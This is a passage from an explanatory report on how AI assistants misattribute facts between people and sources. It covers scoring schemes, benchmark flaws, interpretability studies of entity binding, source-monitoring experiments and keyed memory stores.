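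Errors can also arise after information has been stored correctly. In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, recordings from two monkeys showed that errors occurred when the animals selected information from memory, with no sign that they had forgotten either item. The paper compares this to writing a correct shopping list and then buying the wrong things. An answer that resembles a random guess also doesn't prove that the memory was missing. In *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory*, Matthey, Bays and Dayan (2015) built a model that stores every item in one shared population of simulated neurons, and interference between items still produced answers scattered across the whole range.

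McMaster and colleagues' account closely resembles what happens when an assistant stores both Alexes' times correctly but retrieves the wrong record because the user typed only "Alex". Testers can also easily borrow Tabi and colleagues' method. If an assistant gives 11:15 for Alex Chen, the tester can ask about the other Alex. An answer of 10:45 would suggest that the assistant swapped the two times, while 11:15 for both would suggest that one record is blocking retrieval of the other or has replaced it.

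### Sorting an assistant's wrong answers

The following scoring scheme applies this reasoning to assistants. The tester gives every owner a unique value for the fact in question and then sorts each answer into one of five classes:

- the correct value
- another owner's value
- the same owner's earlier value
- a value found nowhere in the history
- an abstention

Values must be unique. If both Alexes had standups at 10:45, an assistant that confused them would still be marked correct. Earlier values must also be unique, or the tester couldn't tell whether an answer was one person's old value or another's current one. The tester should put abstentions in their own class and report every class as a share of all requests as well as of wrong answers. Otherwise an assistant could appear to get better at telling people apart by answering less often.

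Researchers who study summaries written by language models call a false statement an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the text the model should rely on, and an extrinsic one if the text neither supports nor contradicts it. This distinction doesn't separate misattribution from fabrication. If the store lists Alex Chen's standup at 10:45, the misattributed 11:15 and the invented 2:00 are both intrinsic because they contradict it. If the store has no birthday for Alex Chen and the assistant gives the other Alex's, the misattribution is extrinsic because nothing in the store contradicts it.

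The five classes describe an answer's content but don't identify which step failed. In a case from Deng and colleagues, a store held both an older count of 27 bird species and the updated total of 32, but retrieval returned only the older one. An answer of 27 would be a stale value whether retrieval missed the update or the system never saved it. Deng and Sinchaisri's wrong-person exposure covers only an earlier stage, the memory block.

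A value found nowhere in the history can also have several origins. *MemGuard* (2026) classifies hallucinated answers by whether they come from the stored memory, the retrieved context or the writing of the answer. One category covers answers that a model takes from its training data because it treats a personal question as one about general knowledge. If a user asks which book a friend recommended and the store has no record of it, the model may name a popular title. That answer is invented relative to the user's history, even though the book exists.

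### Correcting for chance

Some invented answers will match someone else's information by accident. Suppose an office has 20 lockers, and five people, including Alex Chen, have one each. If the assistant guesses at random and gets Alex Chen's locker wrong, it has named one of the 19 others, four of which belong to colleagues. About 21 percent of its wrong guesses (4/19) will therefore look like misattributions.

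Now suppose that the assistant gives 100 wrong answers about lockers, and 60 of them name a colleague's. Subtracting 21 from 60 would overcorrect, because that assumes all 100 answers were guesses. The other 40 answers provide a better starting point. They name lockers that belong to nobody, so under this model they must be guesses. Wrong guesses land on such lockers 15 times out of 19, which means that 40 of them imply about 51 guesses in all. About 11 of those hit a colleague's locker by accident, leaving 49 binding errors. The general formula is:

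binding errors = (S − cW) / (1 − c)

W is the number of wrong answers, S is the number of those that give another owner's value, and c is the share of wrong guesses that would do so by chance. Here, (60 − 21.05) / 0.789 is about 49. This estimate is rough because there are only 100 wrong answers. If they are independent, the 95 percent range is about 37 to 61.

Earlier values complicate the count. Suppose Alex Chen used to have a different locker, which nobody uses now, and that of the 40 remaining answers, 12 name the old locker and 28 name lockers nobody in the test ever had. Only 14 of the 19 wrong lockers are in that last group, so its 28 answers imply 38 guesses in total. About eight of those guesses would name a colleague's locker and two would name Alex Chen's old one. Subtracting them leaves 52 errors of person and 10 errors of time.

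The calculation assumes that a guessing assistant chooses every locker equally often, but language models may well produce some values more often than others. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with the memory store empty. If 40 percent of the wrong guesses in that trial are one of the four colleagues' lockers, the original 60 answers contain about 33 binding errors instead of 49. The tester can also rotate the values among owners from one trial to the next, so that a number the model produces often is equally often correct, a colleague's or nobody's. Mieth and colleagues similarly used each of their word lists equally often as kitchen items, bathroom items and new items.

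Such a correction doesn't catch informed guesses. An assistant that can't find Alex Chen's locker number may choose one from its prompt, where every number belongs to someone, so the guess looks like a misattribution. Asking about a person whose locker never came up can help. If the assistant still gives a colleague's number, it is choosing from the available values instead of confusing two people's locker numbers. Checking whose numbers it gives can also help. Errors that mostly involve the other Alex suggest a confusion of names, while errors spread evenly over four colleagues look more like informed guesses.

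### Removing the competing fact

A tester can find the cause more directly by deleting the competing fact and asking again. For example, if the assistant says that Alex Chen's standup is at 11:15, the tester removes the other Alex's record and repeats the question. This test is a proposal. The closest studies delete facts to find out whether systems really forget them.

The new answer would narrow down the explanation:

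- If the assistant now answers 10:45, it could find the right record all along, and the competing one was getting in the way.
- If it abstains, the correct time may be missing from the store or beyond the reach of retrieval.
- If it still answers 11:15, the time may survive in a summary or an old chat, or the model may have arrived at it without the record.
- If it gives a third colleague's time, it may be choosing from whatever values are available.

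One before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and any change to the prompt can alter the result. The tester should ask the question repeatedly with the full store, without the other Alex's record, and without an unrelated record of similar length. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers 11:15 in 12 of 20 attempts with the full store, 11 of 20 without the unrelated record, and 2 of 20 without the other Alex's record. That would be good evidence that the other Alex's record caused most of the errors.

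*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model can still give a fact after it is deleted from the database the model consults. In one example, a reworded copy of the fact survived the deletion and led the model to the same answer. In another, the deletion was complete, but retrieval returned a similar record about the same subject, and the model gave a plausible wrong answer. Models answered from their own training at an estimated rate of only 0.11 percent. A removal test must therefore delete every copy of the competing fact, and even then another record may take its place.

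*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) compares an assistant's answers with a record present, with the record edited out, and with the memory rebuilt without ever storing it. In 77 of 96 histories, the assistant gave exactly the same answer after the edit as after the rebuild. Matching answers can still be wrong. In one history the right answer was 38, but the assistant answered 37 in every condition, including with the record present, so the deletion did not cause the error. For the removal test, a rebuilt store would be a safer comparison than an edited one, because summaries may already include the other Alex's standup time before anyone deletes the record.

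Researchers can also create an error whose cause they know. *MemDoctor* (2026) uses a language model to edit an assistant's records and simulate particular faults. To simulate a failure to save a fact, the model removes everything that states or implies the correct answer and leaves the other wording unchanged. The researchers can then check whether their diagnostic method identifies the stage that failed. A similar edit that changed only the name attached to a fact would create a misattribution with a known cause.

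### True facts in a false combination

A common way to check a longer answer is to split it into short statements, verify each one separately, and calculate the share that the reference material supports. FActScore, a widely used measure of this kind, checks biographies against Wikipedia.

Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* how this method misses misattributions. They asked the language model Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model's biography gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Every statement had support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the biography scored 100 percent even though it combined two men into one.

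D-FActScore adds two steps to FActScore. It first groups statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. In another example, a biography that blended three men named John Hemming scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belonged to several people and gave the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each name. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

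| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would perceive | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT's biographies covered about as many people as a reader would notice, whereas Llama's typically combined facts about more than one person into a single life. The choice of measure also changed the ranking. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences faithfully from the passages, but Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate.

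The passages still carried page titles, some of which identified the person in parentheses, so the models often had labels they could use to tell people apart. A much larger version of Llama did less than two points better in an automated evaluation of all 500 names. That evaluation was more lenient than the human one. On the biographies that the annotators had scored, Llama's D-FActScore was 86.4 in the automated evaluation and 78.4 in the human one. These models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but the flaw in checking statements one at a time does not depend on the model.

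The same flaw would affect an assistant's memory. "Alex has a standup at 11:15" and "Alex works on Harbor" may each match a stored note, even if the notes are about two different Alexes. D-FActScore would catch the mixture only if the checker could sort the notes by person, which Chiang and Lee acknowledge is difficult without something like Wikipedia's separate pages. The owner labels in a private store may be wrong, so a tester needs an independent record of which person each fact is about.

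Statements can also wrongly join facts, as well as people. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first, and D-FActScore does not test for such connections. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) examines the broader problem using MontageLie, a set of texts in which each claim agrees with the original but the combination is misleading.

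### Errors in the answer key and the judge

A test can also misreport misattributions because its own answers are wrong. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the most widely used tests of long-term memory in language models. It includes questions about long conversations, and a language model usually grades the replies against an answer key. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), which Penfield Labs published in its own newsletter with a list of errors and the scripts it used, examined both the key and the grader.

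Penfield Labs found errors that affect scoring in 99 of the answer key's 1,540 answers, or 6.4 percent, so a perfect system could score only about 93.6 percent. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, and an assistant gets the point only if it makes the same mistake. The key also contains an invented detail. It names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search term that the systems under test do not receive.

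To test GPT-4o mini as a grader, Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and submitted it with the prompts from published evaluations. The grader accepted 62.81 percent of the answers that stayed on topic but missed every specific detail, while it caught about 89 percent of wrong names and dates.

The second figure matters more for misattribution, since giving one Alex's time for the other's is a specific error. But the gap between the two figures can distort comparisons. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one gives another person's details and the other gives vague replies. If all the correct answers were accepted, and the wrong ones were accepted at the audited rates, the first assistant would score about 82 and the second about 93. A developer relying on those scores would think the second had the better memory,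 although both remembered the same number of facts.

A later test, LoCoMo-Plus, adds new questions and a better grading method, but Penfield Labs reports that it keeps all 1,540 original questions, including their errors. Its developers checked the new method only on the questions they had added. For short factual answers, a test with unique values doesn't need a language model as grader, because a program can look up each answer in the list of owners.

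## Experiments on how language models link facts to names and speakers

Even when a memory block lists both Alexes' standup times with the right name beside each, the model still has to match the time to the person. Researchers study this last step with short prompts such as "Ann likes tea, Bo likes coffee. What does Bo like?" Each prompt contains everything the model needs, so a missing note or a failed search can't explain a wrong answer.

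Most of these experiments use open models, which researchers can download, inspect and alter. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its dozens of layers. In a technique called patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activations carried information that the model uses to answer.

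### Swapping the links

Much of the later work builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* by Feng and Steinhardt (2023). They told a model, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches a marker, which they called a binding ID, to each name and its matching country. Alice and France share one ID, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's ID. The ID only distinguishes the second pair from the first and carries no information about Bob or Thailand.

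Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that the model simply adds the ID to the rest of the activations:

activations for "France" = part for France + ID of the first pair

activations for "Thailand" = part for Thailand + ID of the second pair

To test this idea, the researchers averaged over 500 samples with different countries, which canceled out the countries' own contributions and left only the difference between the two IDs. They then added that difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. This swapped the two IDs but left the information about each country in place. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA still gave the original, correct answer.

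| What the researchers swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| The names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of IDs made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The fourth row is the most convincing because the two swaps canceled out. If they had merely damaged the model, its answers would have gotten worse.

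In another test, Feng and Steinhardt chose the IDs for the two pairs themselves. When the IDs were very similar, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. IDs taken from a task about colored shapes also worked on the capitals task. In prompts with three people, they gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the capitals task's own IDs and 33 percent for guessing.

These prompts contained only two or three pairs, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) repeated the swap on arbitrary tokens in new pairings. Swapping IDs reversed the answer more often when the vocabulary was larger, and less often when particular tokens tended to appear in one role. Models therefore seem to develop binding IDs when their training data is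 too varied for them to rely on familiar pairings.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and keeps copies of the character's and container's marks with the drink. When the question mentions the same character and container, the model creates matching copies at the end of the prompt and uses them to find the drink. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

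The researchers copied activations from the end of one story's prompt to the end of another's. In the first story, the right answer was tea, which was the first drink mentioned. In the second, beer came first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. When they copied activations at layers 34 to 52 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activations encoded the answer's position in the list of drinks, so the model retrieved the first drink in the second story. Copying activations after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the drink itself.

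A fault in the pointer would therefore make the model name another character's drink, even though every fact in the story was intact. But the researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly, 80 in all, so the experiment shows how binding works but not how often it fails. They report the same mechanism in models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Language models do not seem to keep a lasting summary of who has what. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested a model with two entities and found that the right entity's color was only slightly easier to read from the activations than the other's. That advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The model instead reread the original passage when a question required it. If an assistant has kept only "Alex's standup is at 11:15", the model has no original passage to reread.

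### Place, name and pointer

Finding an answer by its place in a list works well when the list is short. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three methods:

- The positional mechanism finds the answer by its group's place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as a person's name, to find what goes with it.
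- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts that would make them lead to different ones. One prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answer to the second prompt is pie, which comes second in its list. The researchers copied the model's activations from the end of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The model's answer about Tim then depended on what information those activations carried.

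| What the patched activations carry | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Second place in the list | jam |
| The name Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many others came from nearby positions. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for much of this, and which of them mattered more depended on word order. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the sentence. A model processes text from left to right, so the activations for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", and the model needs the reflexive pointer.

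Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives every place *i* in the list a score. In simplified notation:

score(i) = position weight × bell curve(i) + name weight, if the name is at i + pointer weight, if the pointer leads to i

The bell curve is centered on the place that the positional mechanism indicates, and it is wider for places in the middle of the list. For one small model, Gemma 2, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every place the same probability.

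The researchers deliberately made the mechanisms disagree, so the 20 percent figure is not an accuracy rate. When they made position agree with the name or the pointer, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position explained Gemma 2's behavior well at the ends of a list but much less well in the middle.

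The mechanisms weakened when Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the prompt by adding filler sentences between the groups. The name had less influence, and with 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

In all the examples above, everyone has a different name. If two people are called Alex, the name matches both, and the model has to rely on a surname, a project or some other detail. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When people shared a name, some agents correctly chose the email tool but selected the wrong Alex. Models from every family tested made wrong-entity errors of some kind, but none chose the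 wrong tool. The test recorded the agents' actions but not their activations, so its results don't establish whether the shared name disrupted the lexical mechanism.

### How many pairs a model can keep apart

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall declines as a prompt contains more entity-task pairs. They gave 30 open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, a list that assigned a task to each of several entities, then asked for one entity's task. A model's threshold was the smallest number of pairs at which its accuracy fell more than halfway from its single-pair score to chance. If a model is right 95 percent of the time with one pair and chance is 4 percent, the halfway point is about 50 percent, so the model may still answer almost half of the questions correctly at its threshold.

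The median threshold was 3 pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Thresholds in both groups ranged from 3 to 24, the highest number tested. Size alone did not explain the difference. The threshold for the older Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For the newer Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 3 pairs at half a billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. Training a model to follow instructions did not change the threshold in the one family where the researchers could compare versions.

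Adding 256 tokens of irrelevant text before the question lowered the median accuracy of eight models from 54 percent to 20 percent when the prompt contained eight pairs. The irrelevant text also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained only one pair, by a median of about 14 percentage points across 12 models, so confusion between pairs did not cause the entire drop.

These numbers don't apply directly to current assistants, which use far more capable models. Even in the same line of research, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 97.9 percent of the time with eight pairs and a short block of random tokens. The growth in errors is more informative than any particular threshold.

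These errors are also not all misattributions. The models chose from 25 possible tasks, so with eight pairs in the prompt, seven of the 24 wrong choices belonged to another entity. A model that guessed at random would name another entity's task in 29 percent of its wrong answers. Such an answer lowers a recall score by the same amount as naming a task that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

### Links that a model holds but doesn't use

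A recall score also can't show whether the model lost a link or failed to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple formula:

recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

Here *b* is the chance of guessing correctly, *s* is the probability that the model retains the link, and *a* is the probability that it can find a link it has retained. A model that retains half of the links and can find all of those has the same recall as a model that retains every link but can find only half.

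To separate the two, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained a probe, a simple statistical program, to read the correct answer from a model's activations. They tested it on prompts with eight pairs, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. The probe was right about 32 percent of the time on average across 14 models, and 65 percent of the time in the best case, compared with 12.5 percent for choosing at random among the eight tasks. When the researchers kept the list the same but asked about a different entity, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so it was reading the link itself and not just the presence of a word in the prompt.

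Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activations toward the probe's answer. In a separate test with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. It also made 3 to 36 percent of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. So in some cases the model had the right link and could have used it, much like the monkeys that chose the wrong item from an intact memory. In many other cases, the probe did not detect the link either.

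In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters and found that the activations for one character's description also contained the previous character's trait. The model used this copy to work out who came after whom and whether two neighbors had opposite traits. But when asked for the name of the tall character, it did not use the copy and relied on the activations from that character's own description.

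One experiment tested sentences that require two links on the same word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance when it had to complete a sentence about who did what. Much larger open models also made frequent mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost always right. A memory system that condenses facts about two people into one sentence may therefore cause weaker models to make errors that separate notes would avoid.

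### Whether a model can tell its own words from the user's

Chat software marks which turns come from the user and which from the assistant, but a model may not keep a permanent internal label for either. Bogdan and Lindsey studied conversations in which the user and assistant took turns describing characters. They found that activations depended on whether an earlier speaker was the same as the current one. They found no lasting "user slot" or "assistant slot", and no special treatment of what the assistant said about itself. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 12 of 25 models had no detectable internal marker that set their own messages apart from all others.

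*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested the ability directly. The term "reality monitoring" comes from research on how people tell their own thoughts from things they perceived. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term for a different problem: telling whether a model's answer came from text in the prompt or from its training.

Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In half of the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to supply a second. It then labeled the second word "external" (the user's) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

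In the first experiment, the models judged the source of each word soon after it appeared, either in the same reply or a few turns later. Every model identified all of its own words correctly. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because each model had only just produced the word and a tendency to answer "internal" would also have raised its score. Accuracy for the user's words ranged from 47.9 percent, for the smallest Gemma when the steps came in separate turns, to 100 percent.

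Many of these errors began when the model wrote a different word from the one the user had supplied, and it then often attributed that word to itself. When the word was copied correctly, the researchers' statistical model predicted an accuracy of about 91 percent for the smallest Gemma and at least 95 percent for the other models it could estimate reliably. But when the steps were in separate turns, the smallest Gemma was right about only 53.5 percent of the words it had copied correctly, so copying failures did not explain all the errors.

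### What a delay and feedback changed

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before judging the source of 10 or 20 words in the same conversation. Ranjan and colleagues ran 4,800 such conversations, half of them with feedback after each response, and collected 72,000 judgments. The user's words and the model's own were equally common, so the last column is a simple average of the other two.

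| Condition | User's words correct | Model's own words correct | All words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The models scored higher on the user's words mostly because they favored the answer "external", like the participant in the source-memory example who remembered nothing and usually guessed the same source. Without feedback, the models attributed 76 percent of the user's words to the user, but also 62 percent of their own. One of the larger Gemma models attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

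The models received feedback on whether their last judgment was right. On average, this made them answer "external" less often but did not make them better at telling the two sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the change as more than a shift in bias, but overall accuracy did not rise.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone distinguishes two things regardless of which answer they favor. It compares how often a model calls its own words "internal" with how often it says the same of the user's:

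d′ = z(own words called "internal") − z(user's words called "internal")

The function *z* converts each rate into a distance on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the sources apart, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84 percent accuracy on both kinds of word if the model favors neither answer. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones.

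In the shorter conversations, feedback raised Llama 3.3's score to 2.28. It lowered the smallest Gemma's to −0.95, which means this model tended to give the opposite of the right answer. Random guessing would score near zero, so the model must have had some information about the source, but the feedback seems to have made it use that information in reverse.

Copying failures can't explain the delayed errors. The models' own words involved no copying, yet the models got those wrong most often. Even for the user's words, leaving out failed copies made little difference. Without feedback, accuracy was 79.1 percent for words the models had copied correctly and 67.9 percent for the rest. With feedback, it was 53.4 percent for correctly copied words and 58.8 percent for the rest. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7.

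In the immediate test, models were more confident when they were correct, but after the delay their confidence was almost no guide to which judgments were right. On the six-point scale, correct answers then had ratings 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Which model was answering mattered far more. Feedback made Llama 3.3 more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it also tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. This was partly because its confidence differed between its own words and the user's, so a single threshold for trusting its answers would have been misleading.

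### How far the results reach

Word pairs are a narrow test because an assistant usually has to distinguish the user's statements from its own suggestions, retrieved documents and other people's messages, which differ in style and content in ways that single words don't. All six models are also much less capable than the best current models. Llama 3.3 scored much better than the others, which suggests that the ability varies too widely for the average score to predict how another model will do.

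The delay took place within one conversation and involved no memory store, so the experiment can't show what happens when an assistant saves a note and reads it weeks later. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum prompt length at their software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, some of the early word pairs may have dropped out of the prompt, and the models would have had to guess.

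*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when the researchers also added activations representing "bread" earlier in the conversation. It therefore seems to have checked the reply against its own earlier activations, which a plain transcript doesn't contain. But the question came in the next turn, and an assistant that starts a new conversation from saved notes no longer has those activations.

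The bias toward "external" could still affect how a model reads stored memory. If an assistant saves its own suggestion without recording the source, a model with the same bias may later attribute it to the user. Users of coding agents have also reported this confusion.

People make errors in the same direction on similar word-pair tests. They do better than chance but far from perfectly, and they often report seeing a word they had only imagined. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the models fit the source-monitoring framework, because words from outside should carry more perceptual and contextual detail. But most of the models could hardly tell the sources apart, and a simple preference for one answer would produce the same advantage for the user's words.

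The models also differ from people in how they handle pairs of closely related words. In people, related words make false memories more likely because the imagined word comes to mind so easily that it leaves little trace of mental effort. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on source judgments after a delay, and it made copying slightly more accurate in the immediate test.

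## Tests of memory stores: same names, changed facts and lost sources

A model that never confuses names within a prompt will still answer wrongly if its memory store supplies only the wrong fact. Researchers look for such errors by comparing the store's records with what users said or by inspecting the memory block before it reaches the model. A test that scores only final answers can miss these errors because the model may happen to use the right fact.

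### Looking inside the memory block

Deng and Sinchaisri generated five sets of messages for their controlled test. Each set had 160 series of messages, each about one detail that could change, such as a person's meeting time or a project's deadline. Some details never changed, while others changed up to four times. Another 1,000 messages served as filler. No two series in a set shared a value, so a program could identify the owner of any value in a block by matching the text.

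The requests were unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at", and the system had the recipient's identity. Each set had 240 requests, for a total of 1,200. Each memory block could hold up to six facts and 800 characters.

From their labels for individual facts (relevant, about the intended person, current), Deng and Sinchaisri derive three indicators for the whole block, given here in simpler notation:

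- C is 1 if the block contains the intended person's current value.
- S is 1 if it contains one of that person's earlier values.
- W is 1 if it contains a value for someone else whose name matches the request.

A block is clean when it has the current value and neither kind of wrong one:

clean = C × (1 − S) × (1 − W)

A block with 10:45, 9:30 and 11:15 has C = S = W = 1, so it scores zero, although it would get full marks on a recall test. If the store holds no answer, C can't be 1, and the block counts as clean only if it contains no value of the requested kind for anyone with a matching name.

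### Replacing old values

The main system in the test retires old values by key, so retrieval searches only active facts, with at most one value per key. To measure the effect, Deng and Sinchaisri gave the same facts to a store that ignored the keys.

| Share of 1,200 memory blocks | With keys | Without keys |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the current value | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Contain an old value | 0% | 70.3% |
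| Contain another person's value | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Clean | 87.7% | 24.7% |

No old values appeared in 1,200 blocks, so the true rate is probably no higher than about 0.5 percent. The test overstates the benefit for ordinary users, because 80 percent of the series included a change. If 70 percent of details never changed, the store without keys would produce clean blocks 60.3 percent of the time, still well below 87.7 percent.

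Wrong-person exposure moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.4 percent without keys to 12.1 percent with them. Without keys, old versions of the right person's standup probably fill the six places in the block and leave little room for entries about the other Alex. A developer who fixes stale values may therefore see more wrong-person exposure even though the system is no worse at telling people apart.

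The search method mattered much less than the state of the store. A standard word-matching search produced clean blocks 87.3 percent of the time when it was given the recipient's name and searched only active facts. Under the same conditions, a search by similarity of meaning reached 83.6 percent because it returned more facts about people with the same first name.

Telling the model to prefer the most recent value helped much less than removing old values from the search. One small model completed 62.9 percent of messages correctly when the word search covered both old and current facts. This rose to 65.4 percent with the instruction, and to 84.2 percent when old values were removed from the search instead.

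### When a fact gets the wrong key

Keyed replacement works only if the system recognizes that two messages are about the same detail. Deng and Sinchaisri introduced missed merges (two keys for one detail) and false merges (one key for two details) at several rates.

| Error rate | Old value in block after missed merges | Clean | Current value lost after false merges | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
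| 0% | 0% | 87.7% | 0% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 79.7% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 73.0% | 12.5% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 55.3% |

Missed merges and false merges reduce the share of clean blocks by similar amounts, but a missed merge usually leaves the current value in the block, where the model may choose it. After a false merge, no active fact contains the current value, and nothing in the block indicates that it is missing.

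The choice of key can cause either error. When one person had both a standup and a sync (another regular meeting), a key for "meetings" in general lost half of the current values, while a key that named the specific meeting lost none. But a more specific key can more easily fail to match a reworded update.

When messages arrived late and out of order in 30 percent of the series, the share of clean blocks fell to 74.7 percent because the store treated the last value to arrive as the current one. Ordering the updates by the time stated in each message restored the original result, though this depends on the stated times being right.

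Language models were worse at assigning keys than their accuracy suggested. Deng and Sinchaisri had a model reword the messages, then compared how a simple rule and four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters assigned keys. The rule found 80.7 percent of the correct keys, and 78.1 percent of its blocks were clean. The models found at least 98 percent of the keys, but only 56.0 to 64.4 percent of their blocks were clean.

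The difference lay in the type of mistake. The rule gave no key to 245 of 1,268 messages, but it never gave a wrong one. The models left only 5 to 25 messages without a key but gave 13 to 93 the wrong one, often by confusing a person's meeting room with the meeting time. These mistakes don't fully explain the losses. The best model gave 13 messages the wrong key, which could have affected at most about 52 of the 720 requests, yet the current value was missing for 198.

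None of the models filed a fact under the wrong person, so the false merge from the earlier example, in which the other Alex's 11:15 replaces Alex Chen's 10:45, never happened here. The messages seem to have made this error unlikely by using full names, since the published example of a stored fact gives the name "Alex Rivera".

Real conversations also don't come with a list of possible details. To test models without such a list, Deng and Sinchaisri used 32 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. One model assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages and never gave the old and new answers to a question the same key. Showing the model its existing keys helped it match 2 of the 32 pairs, but it also made false merges more likely by raising the share of keys that unrelated questions had in common from 4.2 to 29.4 percent. These were small models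 without special training for the task, so stronger or specially trained models may do better.

### Two people with the same first name

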